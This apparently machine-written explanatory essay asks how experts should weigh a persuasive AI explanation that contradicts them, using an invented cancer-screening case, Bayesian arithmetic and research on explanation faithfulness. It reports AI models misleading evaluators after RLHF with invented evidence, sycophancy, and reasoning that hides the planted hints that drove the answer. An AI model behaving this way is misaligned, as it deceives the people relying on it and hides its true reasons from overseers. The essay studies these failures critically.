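# Persuasive explanations as weak evidence when an AI disagrees with experts

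## The problem: an AI rejects the expert view and explains why

Large language models, the AI systems that generate text, give reasons along with their answers. Most of the time a specialist would have given the same answer, and the reasons matter little. Sometimes, though, the system reaches a conclusion that most of the relevant experts reject or would not have reached, and supports it with a well-written explanation. The experts then have to decide how much weight to give that explanation. They may base policy on a mistake if they defer too easily, but dismissing the AI out of habit may leave them with an error of their own that it had correctly identified.

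### An invented screening case

In this invented case, a national panel of medical specialists writes guidelines on cancer screening, the testing of people who have no symptoms. The panel favours keeping a long-running programme. A health ministry asks an AI system to review the same evidence, and the AI recommends ending the programme. It gives five pages of orderly, well-referenced reasons, and nobody on the panel finds an obvious mistake on a first reading.

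The five pages contain three kinds of claim. The factual claim is that the programme does not lower deaths. The methodological claim is that only the newer trials should count, because treatment has improved so much since the older ones. The value claim is that the panel gave too little weight, relative to the lives saved, to false alarms and to the treatment of tumours that would never have caused trouble.

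These claims depend on one another. The claim "does not lower deaths" holds only if the reader accepts the choice of trials, because including the older trials brings back a small benefit. If there is no benefit, the value claim hardly matters, since even mild harms are then enough to tip the balance. If there is a small benefit, the recommendation depends almost entirely on the value claim. A panel member who readily accepts the trial selection may not notice how much of the recommendation she has accepted with it.

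Human experts have had this argument among themselves, weighing the same number differently. AuntMinnie's *Swiss board repeats call to abolish breast screening* reports that the Swiss Medical Board recommended that Switzerland start no new mammography programmes and put a time limit on the existing ones, with the benefit put at one breast cancer death prevented per 1,000 women screened. Biller-Andorno and Jüni, who had both sat on the board's expert panel, gave the ethical premise in The ASCO Post's *Swiss Medical Board Members Discuss Recommendation to Phase Out Mammography Screening*: a public health programme that does not clearly do more good than harm is hard to justify. In *Swiss Medical Board Recommendation to End Mammography Screening a Disturbing Proposal*, Lee, a New York radiologist, opposed the recommendation using the same figure, because across millions of eligible women it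 adds up to thousands of deaths avoided.

The disagreement over a British decision in 2026 was more mixed. The UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers on screening, declined to recommend prostate cancer screening for all men. Its final recommendation covers only men with a change in the BRCA2 gene and a family history of cancer, and the government accepted it for England in June, according to Cancer Research UK's *UK NSC recommends prostate cancer screening for men with a BRCA2 gene* (2026). The specialists who objected did so for different reasons, according to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to final recommendation from the UK National Screening Committee*. The urologist Frank Chinegwundoh objected on values, because he thought men could decide for themselves whether the small risk of harm outweighs the benefit. The geneticist Ros Eeles objected on the facts.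 She said her group's trial had found cancers in every year of screening, so a test every two years is not often enough, and that stopping at 61 misses 42% of the cancers in men with the BRCA2 change. The statistician Adam Brentnall objected to the method. He had seen the computer model behind the draft recommendation and argued that it badly overestimated overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would otherwise never have been noticed in the man's lifetime.

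Value judgments are the easiest of these to miss, because a technical setting can contain them. The UK National Screening Committee's *Prostate Cancer Screening Economic Model* (2026) measures health in quality-adjusted life years. A year in perfect health counts as one, and a year with pain or other unpleasant symptoms might count as three quarters. The model then values each quality-adjusted year at £20,000 and subtracts the cost of the programme. The committee acknowledges that people still dispute the right threshold. In the invented case, a number like this might appear in a table on page four, and a reader could easily mistake it for a finding.

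### Three readings of the disagreement

The simplest reading is that the AI is right. The panel may have relied for decades on a trial that no longer resembles current care, and an outside reviewer with no attachment to that trial may be the first to notice. Developers want their systems to point out such problems. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, asks Claude to "disagree with experts when it has good reason to".

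The AI may also have made a mistake. It may have misread a table, counted one trial twice, or treated a trial too small to detect a benefit as proof that there is none. This last mistake is easy to make and hard to notice in a well-written explanation. The claim "the programme does not lower deaths" can also be true or false depending on whether it means deaths from all causes or deaths from the disease being screened for. In a large British trial of a single prostate blood test, summarised by the UK National Screening Committee, men invited to take the test had a 0.09 percentage point lower risk of dying from prostate cancer after 15 years, but their overall survival did not change. An AI that confused these two measures would draw a false conclusion from a true premise.

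The remaining possibility is that the AI has its facts right but gives more weight than the panel does to avoiding a needless biopsy. Over more than 20 years, screening for prostate cancer prevents about one death from the disease for every 456 men invited. It also raises the number of men diagnosed by about 30%, and roughly half of those extra cases are probably overdiagnosis. Two thirds of men who have prostate surgery have moderate or severe erectile dysfunction six months later. Deciding whether to screen requires a judgment, which these figures can't provide, about how many needless treatments are acceptable to prevent one death.

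Anthropic accepts that both of the less flattering readings could apply to its own models, since training may leave them with "mistaken beliefs or flawed values", possibly without the models being aware of it. But an AI's values can differ from the panel's without being flawed. Its priorities might be ones no patient would endorse, or they might be closer to what patients want than the panel's are.

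More than one of these readings can apply to the same document. The AI could be right to discount the older trials, wrong about what the newer ones found, and unusually averse to false alarms. The panel should write a new guideline where the AI is right and correct its mistakes where it is wrong. Where they differ over how much false alarms matter, the question is whose weighting should govern, and a cancer specialist arguably has no more standing on that than the people invited for screening. But the five pages could look much the same whichever readings apply. If a mistaken AI would have written an equally good explanation, the quality of the explanation is no evidence that the AI is right (in statistical terms, the likelihood ratio is 1).

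### Two questions an explanation might answer

A panel member who asks the AI "why?" may want to know whether its conclusion is correct or how it got there. A doctor explaining a diagnosis to a colleague usually answers both questions at once, by giving her argument along with the history of her thinking. But a language model's argument for a conclusion may not describe how the model reached it, so answering one question may not answer the other. The invented case could involve either question.

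Suppose the model reached its answer because it excluded the older trials as unrandomised, and the five pages accurately report this. In fact, the trials were randomised, and the model had misread a description of them. The panel now knows how the model reached its conclusion, but the conclusion has lost its support because it depended on that misreading.

Now suppose instead that the ministry mentioned a need for savings in its request, and that this tipped the model towards closure. The five pages contain an argument based on the trials and no mention of savings. The argument happens to be sound. The trials are described accurately, the reasons for excluding the older ones are good, and a careful statistician would agree with it. The text is therefore a good case for ending the programme but a false account of how the model reached its answer.

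Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches what actually determined the answer, and plausible if people find it convincing. This form of the distinction goes back to Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who stressed, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), that an explanation can have either property without the other. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that a persuasive but unfaithful explanation can hide a model's reliance on a spurious pattern or on evidence that does not support the answer. Both versions of the screening case are familiar in this literature. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can give a wrong answer with a faithful account of its reasoning, and that a convincing account can leave out the factors that produced the answer.

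Herrewijnen and colleagues advise people doing high-stakes work to treat a model's explanation as an argument to evaluate rather than as a report on the model's inner workings. This is sensible for the screening panel, up to a point, because the panel can look up whether a given trial was randomised, regardless of what happened inside the AI. But they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which is somewhat hard to reconcile with their advice.

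Asking how much of the argument the reader can check probably reconciles them. Five pages cannot discuss every trial, so each sentence may be true while the selection is lopsided. If the word "savings" had tipped a model towards closure, its selection would probably be lopsided. A panel with time to go through the whole literature can ignore how the AI arrived at its view, but a panel that checks six references and trusts the rest is relying on the process that chose them. For that second panel, the second question is therefore relevant to the first.

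### What kind of text the panel is reading

Current models often write a long reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer. Users of the leading commercial models mostly cannot read this trace to try to work out how a model reached its view. OpenAI does not show the text of its models' reasoning through its API, the interface through which other software calls a model. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, describes a similar arrangement in which users see at most a summary of the trace, written by a different model. Many of the company's models return no summary unless the developer asks for one. Someone who asks for the internal reasoning in the answer itself may get a refusal.

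Access to the full trace would not settle the matter either. *State over Tokens* (2025) points out that a trace can read like a logical derivation and give a valid route to the answer even if the model reached the answer another way. Anthropic writes that it wants Claude's visible reasoning to reflect the true reasoning behind its behaviour. That is a goal for training, and only experiments can show how closely a model meets it.

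The five pages in the screening case are most likely part of the answer, not the trace or a summary of it. If the ministry asked for the reasons after receiving the recommendation, the pages are a post-hoc explanation (reasons written to support an answer that was already fixed). If the recommendation and reasons arrived together, the panel cannot tell whether the explanation is post-hoc, even from the order of the paragraphs, because the model may have reached its recommendation of closure in the hidden trace before writing the reasons.

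*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) distinguishes two effects an explanation can have on its readers. It is persuasive if it makes people accept an answer more often, and informative if it raises acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones. Suppose the panel receives 20 recommendations from the AI, ten of them right, and without explanations would accept five of the right ones and five of the wrong ones. If the explanations raise this to eight of each, they have persuaded the panel without helping it tell which recommendations to trust. They have informed the panel if it accepts eight of the right ones and still only five of the wrong ones.

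This kind of counting requires ground truth, an independent standard such as an outcome or a proof, to establish which ten were right. The factual part of the screening dispute has such a standard in principle, since deaths either fall or they do not. The value part is a judgment call, meaning that competent experts can defend more than one option and no ground truth is available. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) observes that mental health clinicians can differ because they hold different clinical philosophies. Averaging their opinions does not resolve that difference or supply the missing standard.

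### Why late feedback makes it worse

People don't need to judge an AI's explanations when they can quickly see its results. A programmer who doubts an AI's bug fix can run the tests. After a few hundred fixes, she has a track record to judge the AI by, which is better evidence than the eloquence of any one explanation.

A screening panel has no quick way to check an AI's advice against outcomes. The trials of prostate screening that the UK National Screening Committee relied on reported deaths after 10, 15, 16 and 23 years. Harms can begin within two weeks of the start of treatment, so a programme's early results are a poor guide to whether its benefits outweigh its harms. Decisions are also rare. The committee considered prostate screening in 2020 and again in 2026. An AI that advised on both decisions would have a record of only two cases, and the long-term results of both would still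 be unknown.

Experts may still disagree even after long follow-up. The committee compared its model's predictions with the 23-year results of a European trial, which came out after the model was built, and found them almost identical on overdiagnosis and deaths prevented. Brentnall judged the version behind the draft against long-term data from the British trial and found its overdiagnosis figures far too high (28% for a single screen at age 50, rising to 82% at age 70). Both used real outcomes, and which trial the model should be judged against is a methodological question, like the AI's preference for newer trials. The UK National Screening Committee has since announced in *The UK NSC’s prostate cancer screening model will remain open* (2026) that the model stays under review, and a £42 million trial called TRANSFORM may deliver early results in as little as two years.

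The panel in the invented case might not get even that much. If it follows the AI and closes the programme everywhere, it loses the comparison that could have shown whether the AI was right. Death rates will keep changing with new drugs and an ageing population, and nobody will be able to tell what they would have been with screening. If the panel keeps the programme for everyone, nobody will be able to tell what they would have been without it. Closing the programme region by region would preserve a comparison and might settle the factual part of the disagreement in about fifteen years, but it would still leave open how many false alarms a prevented death is worth.

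## How much a convincing argument should change a reader's mind

The screening panel has read five good pages and found no mistake in them. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence comes in, can turn that experience into a number. In its odds form the rule is a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

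The panel's evidence is that an expert read the AI's argument for ending the programme and found it convincing. This does not show that the argument is strong, because experts sometimes find bad arguments convincing. The likelihood ratio therefore compares how often the AI's arguments would convince the panel when the AI is right with how often they would when it is wrong.

Suppose the panel gives the factual claim, that the programme does not lower deaths, a 20% chance after hearing the AI's verdict but before reading its reasons. Suppose also that the AI writes well enough to convince the panel 80% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. If the argument convinces the panel, the odds that the claim is true should rise by a factor of 80/60, or about 1.33. That takes them from 1:4 to 1:3, which raises the probability from 20% to 25%.

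Suppose instead that the panel's statistician ignores the AI's explanation and recalculates the death rates from the trials' own tables. A true claim passes this check 80% of the time and a false one 4% of the time. The ratio is 20, so the odds become 5 to 1 and the probability rises to 83%. True claims succeed equally often in both examples, so the difference comes entirely from how often false claims succeed. To judge how far to trust its own reaction, a panel should ask how often it would have reacted the same way to a mistaken AI.

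The same rates also determine how far an unconvincing explanation should lower the probability. If the five pages fail to persuade, the ratio is 20/40, and the probability falls from 20% to 11%. A panel that raises its estimate after convincing explanations but never lowers it after unconvincing ones will drift towards the AI's view whether or not that view is true.

Agreement among the panel's members adds less than it seems to, because their reactions are not independent. They have read the same text and had similar training, so a flaw that escapes one of them will often escape the rest. If ten members found the argument convincing and their reactions were independent, ten ratios of 1.33 would multiply to about 18, nearly as good as the statistician's check. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) makes the same point about automatic checkers, whose repeated verdicts on one AI answer are not independent.

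All these rates are invented. Researchers can measure the real gap between them, the truth advantage, only on questions whose answers they already know.

### Choosing the best of many drafts

A false claim could convince experts 60% of the time even if a draft picked at random would rarely mislead them, because somebody may have chosen the draft they see from among many.

Suppose a draft has a 50% chance of convincing the panel if the claim is true and a 5% chance if it is false. The panel is then 10 times as likely to be convinced if the claim is true, so a convincing draft raises the panel's confidence in the claim from 20% to 71%. Now suppose the ministry asks for several drafts arguing for the same conclusion and forwards the one most likely to convince the panel.

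Call the chance that a single draft convinces p if the claim is true and q if it is false. When the claim is true, a draft fails with probability 1 − p. If the drafts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The same steps with q give the chance for a false claim. The likelihood ratio for the best of n drafts is therefore

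[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] / [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ]

| Drafts written | Best one convinces if claim is true | Best one convinces if claim is false | Likelihood ratio | A 20% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 10 | 71% |
| 5 | 97% | 23% | 4.3 | 52% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 40% | 2.5 | 38% |
| 50 | nearly 100% | 92% | 1.08 | 21% |

The panel could be reading the same five pages in the first and last rows, because the rows differ only in the number of discarded drafts, which the panel never sees. As n grows, the ratio always falls towards 1 unless q is exactly zero. If q is zero, no false claim can pass the test, so a pass is equally strong evidence however many attempts someone makes.

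The formula depends heavily on the drafts being independent, but drafts by one model on one question tend to cite the same trials and repeat the same misreadings. In the extreme case where all the drafts succeed or fail together, fifty are no better than one and the ratio stays at 10. Partial dependence is probably more realistic. Suppose half of all false claims are so plainly false that no draft could convince the panel, while each draft for the other half has a 10% chance. A single draft still convinces the panel 5% of the time on average, but the best of fifty succeeds for only about half of the false claims, and the ratio levels off near 2. The table also assumes that whoever picks the draft can predict perfectly which one the panel will find most convincing. If their predictions are less accurate, selection lowers the ratio less.

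The same arithmetic applies to "best-of-N", where engineers draw many answers from a model and keep the one that scores highest. Here, though, the candidates can reach different conclusions, so more attempts make it more likely that at least one is right. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, a checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers performs almost as well as a perfect one with few candidates, but with many candidates the success rate hits a ceiling. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) tested this on coding tasks and argues that the ceiling exists in any field where the checker accepts some wrong answers. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), the common selection methods stopped improving before 100 samples, although a correct answer was almost always among them.

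### True facts chosen by one side

Selection can mislead even if every sentence in the chosen text is true. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer must say only true things but can leave facts out. If the buyer treats each favourable fact as though she had come across it by chance, an arguer with enough facts to choose from can make her believe anything.

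His simpler example uses a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Somebody flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. What the listener should conclude depends on why she heard about those three flips:

- If the speaker had picked flips four, six and nine in advance and would have reported them however they landed, each head doubles the odds. The ratio is 8, and the coin favours heads with probability 89%.
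- If the speaker wanted to report three heads, and picked them at random from however many there were, the listener learns only that there were at least three. That is very likely with either coin. The ratio is about 1.4 and the probability 59%.
- If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips were tails. The ratio is 1/16 and the probability falls to 6%.

A panel member who reads that three recent trials found no benefit is in much the same position as this listener. Unless she looks at all the trials herself, she needs to know how the AI chose those three. A rule fixed before anyone saw the results, such as "every randomised trial begun after a given year", brings her close to the first case. But such a rule is also easy to write after seeing the results, and the year may have been chosen to exclude a trial that did find a benefit.

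Where an arguer stops is also informative. In the discussion under his essay, Yudkowsky says that a listener's confidence should climb while the clever arguer keeps making good points and drop sharply when he says "Therefore", because she then knows he has no more. This helps less with the screening report if the ministry asked for five pages, because the AI then stopped when it ran out of space, and the panel can't tell whether it had more trials to cite.

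Yudkowsky's essay warns against using this reasoning as an excuse to ignore unwelcome arguments. People who are annoyed by an argument usually know their own side's best evidence already, so they have no reason to imagine more in their favour. The specialists on the panel know the older trials that found a benefit, so they miss little when the AI leaves those trials out, and any true fact in the five pages is still evidence. A minister who has never heard of the older trials has much more reason to be wary of the same pages.

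### When a sceptical reader can still learn

Economists have modeled what happens when the reader knows that the speaker wants something. Frechette (2017) sorts the main models by whether the reader can verify the message and whether the speaker commits in advance to a way of producing it. "Cheap talk" models have neither feature, disclosure models have verification, and Bayesian persuasion models have commitment.

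*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) gives the classic disclosure model. A salesman holds several pieces of data about his product. He can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them, and the buyer can tell when he is withholding something. A salesman with excellent data will show them, so the buyer infers that a silent salesman's data are less than excellent. This gives a salesman with merely good data a reason to show his too. The same reasoning continues down the scale until only the worst data are worth hiding, and the buyer infers those from his silence. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing strategy, the buyer assumes the worst about anything withheld and the salesman hides nothing that matters, so she learns as much from him as she would from a disinterested witness.

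As Milgrom acknowledges, this result depends on the strong assumption that the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". The panel cannot verify that statement when it comes from a language model.

Milgrom's second version fits the screening case better. In it, the buyer can take in only some of the data, and the salesman reports the most favourable pieces. She assumes that everything left out is no better than the weakest piece he reported. Suppose the literature contains twelve trials and the AI discusses four. A sceptical panel assumes that the other eight are no more favourable to closure than the weakest of the four. If that trial is large, well run and found no benefit, the AI has a respectable case, but if it is tiny, the case is weak. The panel can reason like this only because it knows roughly how many trials exist.

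Milgrom and Roberts (1985) argue in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* that a decision-maker may not need to hear from a rival speaker to learn the truth, provided the decision-maker thinks strategically and knows which variables are relevant and what the speaker wants. For a decision-maker who lacks that knowledge or sophistication, even competition between speakers is not generally enough, though it can help when the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed.

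The condition that readers know what the speaker wants is unusually hard to meet when the speaker is an AI system. Everybody knows that a salesman wants a sale, but the AI's five pages might lean towards closure because the ministry mentioned savings, towards whatever sounds rigorous, or in no particular direction. Unless the panel knows which way they lean, it can't tell which omissions should worry it.

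*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who designs an investigation and must by law report the full result to a judge who knows the design. The judge starts with a 30% belief that the defendant is guilty and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor's best design always reports "guilty" for a guilty defendant and does so three sevenths of the time for an innocent one. A "guilty" report is therefore 7/3 times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if he is innocent, which raises the judge's belief from 30% to exactly 50%, so she convicts.

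Out of 100 defendants, she now convicts all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. She has made no error of reasoning. Her estimates of the probability of guilt still average 30% across all the cases, because she becomes certain of innocence whenever the report favors the defendant. But she reaches the right verdict in 70 cases, as many as if she had acquitted everybody without an investigation. Although the report was real evidence, its only effect on her verdicts was to replace 30 wrongful acquittals with 30 wrongful convictions.

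The same design would work on the panel. Suppose the panel starts out 20% confident that the programme has no benefit, and will end it once that confidence reaches 50%. Someone who wants the programme closed could design a review that always reports "no benefit" when there is none, and also reports it a quarter of the time when there is a benefit. A rational panel would then close the programme in 40% of such cases, and half of those closures would be mistakes.

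Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the speaker cannot distort or conceal the result once he knows it. A language model's training resembles this commitment in one way, because it fixes how the model will tend to respond before the panel asks anything. But the judge in their example knows exactly how often the investigation would accuse an innocent defendant. The panel has no such figure for the AI, so it can't calculate the ratio that keeps the judge from being fooled on average.

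### Training on human approval

Selection can shape an explanation even if nobody writes several drafts and picks one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgments of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those judgments, and then adjust the first model to produce answers with high predicted scores. This makes answers that people would approve of more common. Whether it also makes true answers more common depends on what the people judging them could see.

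Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that best-of-N selection makes a trait more common if it is over-represented among the highest-scoring answers. The change equals N times the covariance between having the trait and q^(N − 1), where q is the answer's reward quantile (its rank, from 0 to 1, among possible answers). When N is large, the weight is concentrated on the top-ranked answers, so a trait can spread even if only a few exceptionally high-scoring answers have it. They derive a matching result for RLHF. Their subject is sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false belief, but the theorem covers any trait, including confident prose or a tidy selection of trials.

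Sycophancy also affects how much weight to give an AI that disagrees with experts. If training pushes a model towards the questioner's opinion, that push does not explain an answer that contradicts the questioner. But the panel has little reason to be reassured by this if the question came from a ministry looking for savings, because an answer that contradicts the experts may still be the one the ministry wanted.

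Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on this kind of persuasion, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used small models that are now long out of date. One answered questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and another wrote short programs. They tried two reward models for the story questions, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and a general one trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

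Thirty-five readers hired online had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, with the story in front of them. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Neither group knew whether an answer came from before or after the training.

With the general reward model, approval of the story answers rose by 9.4 percentage points, and *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell by 1.8. Approval rose by 6.0 points with the more specific reward model and by 14.3 points for programs, with little or no gain in correctness. The most useful figure for judging explanations is how often the evaluators accepted a wrong answer. On questions the models got wrong both before and after training, this rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2% with the general reward model, from 41.0% to 65.1% with the specific one, and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs.

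These false acceptance rates are the denominator of a likelihood ratio. Even if readers had accepted every right answer, the ratio could have been at most about 2.1 before training with the general reward model and about 1.4 after it. Wen and colleagues also report that the earlier model sometimes started out defending one option and finished by defending the other, whereas the trained model argued consistently for its wrong answer and supported it with invented evidence that readers found more believable, or with passages picked from the story.

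The experiment has not held up well as an example of ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that training cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story. When they supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, accuracy under the general reward model rose from 49% to 72%.

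They also tried the newer setup with the stories cut short again. Accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, and they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

Wen's team replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that other training frameworks also commonly shorten texts. They had deliberately withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. The original paper should have disclosed this, and its figures are a poor guide to how much RLHF misleads people in general. The figures are still relevant to cases where the reward can depend only on how an answer sounds, because nothing in the process can check whether it is right. Raters judging a five-page argument about twenty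 years of cancer deaths may not be much better able to check it than that reward model was to check its answers.

Other evidence shows that answers can win approval without being accurate. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On a benchmark called Marketplace, it also produced more empty rhetoric, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how OpenAI's GPT-4o, after an update in April 2025, responded with admiration to a user who claimed to feel like a god and a prophet. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that it had given too much weight to short-term user preferences.

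When Wen's team rewarded their models for correct answers instead of answers that won approval, the models improved at the task, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. Developers can do this where a test or proof checker can mark the answer, but nobody has such a check for the screening recommendation.

### Judging the argument on its merits

A panel member might object that an argument is sound or unsound regardless of who wrote it or how many drafts were discarded. If the trials are real and the inference is valid, the AI's training history is irrelevant, and bringing it up is just a way to avoid answering the argument. Experts have dismissed correct outsiders on similar grounds before. If the panel discounts every argument from an AI by a fixed amount, it will sometimes reject one that it could have confirmed in an afternoon.

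The objection is right about the argument, but the panel has only its own impression that the argument is sound. The reliability of that impression depends on how often the panel misses a flaw. A reader who never missed one could ignore the author and would lose nothing by reading the best of a million drafts.

In the earlier table, a single draft arguing for a false claim gets past the panel 5% of the time, and the best of fifty drafts gets past it 92% of the time. If the panel missed a flaw only once in a thousand drafts, the best of fifty would get past it about 5% of the time, and the likelihood ratio would be about 20, the same as for the statistician's check. The author's methods therefore matter a great deal to a careless reader but fairly little to an extremely careful one. Machine-checking a proof comes close to ideal scrutiny, because the checker examines every step and its verdict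 does not depend on who wrote the proof.

A reader's miss rate can also vary between parts of the same document. A cancer specialist may notice at once that the AI has misdescribed a treatment but overlook a faulty adjustment in the statistics. She can judge the medical claims on their merits but should be more cautious about the statistical ones until a statistician has checked them.

According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Jeremy Fantl holds in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* that people in many ordinary situations know a counterargument is misleading even if they have spent time on it, found each step compelling and located no flaw. Bayes' rule partly supports this when the counterargument's claim starts with a tiny probability. If that probability is one in a thousand, an argument with a likelihood ratio of 20 raises it only to about 2%.

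But the panel started by giving the AI a 20% chance of being right, which is far from knowing that it is wrong. If the panel's members treat their majority view as knowledge, they assume the answer to the question the AI has raised. Ballantyne, in *Let Me Think About It More*, also questions whether being an amateur makes it easier to keep one's knowledge while dismissing a counterargument. An amateur's failure to find a flaw is weak evidence that there is none. But her grounds for her original opinion may be equally weak, so she still isn't entitled to be confident that the argument is wrong.

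## Whether the stated reasons are the ones that produced the answer

The panel's statistician can recalculate the death rates without knowing how the AI arrived at its recommendation, but she needs to know that to find out why the AI disagrees with the panel. If the AI misread a trial, the panel can point this out and ask again. If it gives false alarms more weight than the panel does, correcting its reading of the trials may change nothing. The five pages contain reasons of both kinds, but these help the panel locate the disagreement only if they accurately reflect what determined the answer.

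Researchers have no record of a model's true reasons, so they test the faithfulness of its explanations indirectly. Their main methods are to plant a cause and see whether the explanation mentions it, to examine the model's internal state, and to check whether the explanation helps predict the model's next answer.

### Planting a hint

A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor chose (A). If the model switches to (A), the hint very probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

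Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts with worked examples in which the right answer always had the same letter. The models then often chose that letter for the new question. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and that the explanations defended the wrong answers in detail but never mentioned the pattern.

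In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave hints to two models that write a reasoning trace before they answer. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Traces that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omission.

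The team also trained models on questions that included a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and rewarded them for giving that answer. The models learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often made up an argument for the wrong answer. The team acknowledged that the set-up was contrived, and that the questions may have been too easy for the models to need their reasoning traces.

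Anthropic later wrote in the documentation for several newer Claude models that the test no longer worked because the models hardly used the hints. In 2026 researchers repeated the experiment on thirty models from several developers and found that all of them still followed hints. Newer Claude models did so less than older ones, and models in general followed wrong hints less than right ones.

All thirty models also mentioned a hint more often when it pointed to a wrong answer than to the right one. Part of this gap comes from the experiment's design, because a right hint can change the answer only on a question the model first got wrong, and models sometimes get such a question right on a second attempt without a hint. When the researchers removed questions that a model had answered correctly in any of five attempts without a hint, the median gap shrank from 34 percentage points to 19. Some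 comparisons also rest on very few questions. But *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a larger gap in an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, where R1 mentioned 94.6% of the harmful hints in a set of logic puzzles and fewer than 2% of the helpful ones.

If this pattern holds outside quizzes, a model's failure to mention an influence is weak evidence that the influence misled it. A hint towards the right answer may lead the model to a good argument it had missed, which it then writes down without mentioning the hint.

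Researchers also usually rely on another model to judge whether a trace mentions a hint and relies on it. In the 2026 replication, Claude 3 Opus rated the same traces as much less faithful than the newer Claude Opus 4.8 did. The replication could not reproduce the original R1 results. R1 followed wrong hints far less often than Chen's team had reported, and the newer judge rated its traces as far more faithful. The older judge's figure was close to the published 39%, which suggests that this number depends on the judge as well as on R1. Young similarly found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 points.

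Young tested twelve open-weight models, which mentioned between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints they used, depending on the model. A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only about 28.6% of the answers written for the user. The screening panel is reading one of those answers. For many of the newest commercial models, researchers see only a summary of the trace, so they cannot tell whether a hint was missing from the trace itself or only from the summary.

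Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a missing hint may show only that an explanation is incomplete. A network carries out many computations at once, and a sequential text can report only some of them. In some models, more than half of the traces that the hint test had flagged counted as faithful by other measures. Larger reasoning budgets also made models mention hints far more often, in up to 90% of cases in some settings. The objection is fair, but if a remark about savings tipped the recommendation, a five-page explanation that omits it will mislead the screening panel even if every reason it gives played some part.

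Unfaithful reasoning can also show up without a planted hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Arcuschin and colleagues on models that may answer "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" A sound comparison of X with Y can't have produced both answers.

### Reading the answer before the model writes it

Inside a model, each piece of text becomes a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a probe, a small program that predicts the model's final answer from these numbers alone. If the probe succeeds early, the answer was already present in some form before the text appeared to reach a conclusion.

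In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of guessing the final answer partway through a trace, using DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. The first was a probe. The second was to cut the trace short and make the model answer at once. The third was to give the text so far to another model, which had to name the answer the trace had reached or say that there wasn't one yet. They used MMLU-Redux, whose exam questions mostly require recall, and GPQA-Diamond, whose graduate-level science questions require several steps.

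On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answer were accurate almost from the start, long before a reader could tell from the text which answer it would reach. One question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe predicted R1's answer with more than 90% confidence from the first step, but R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

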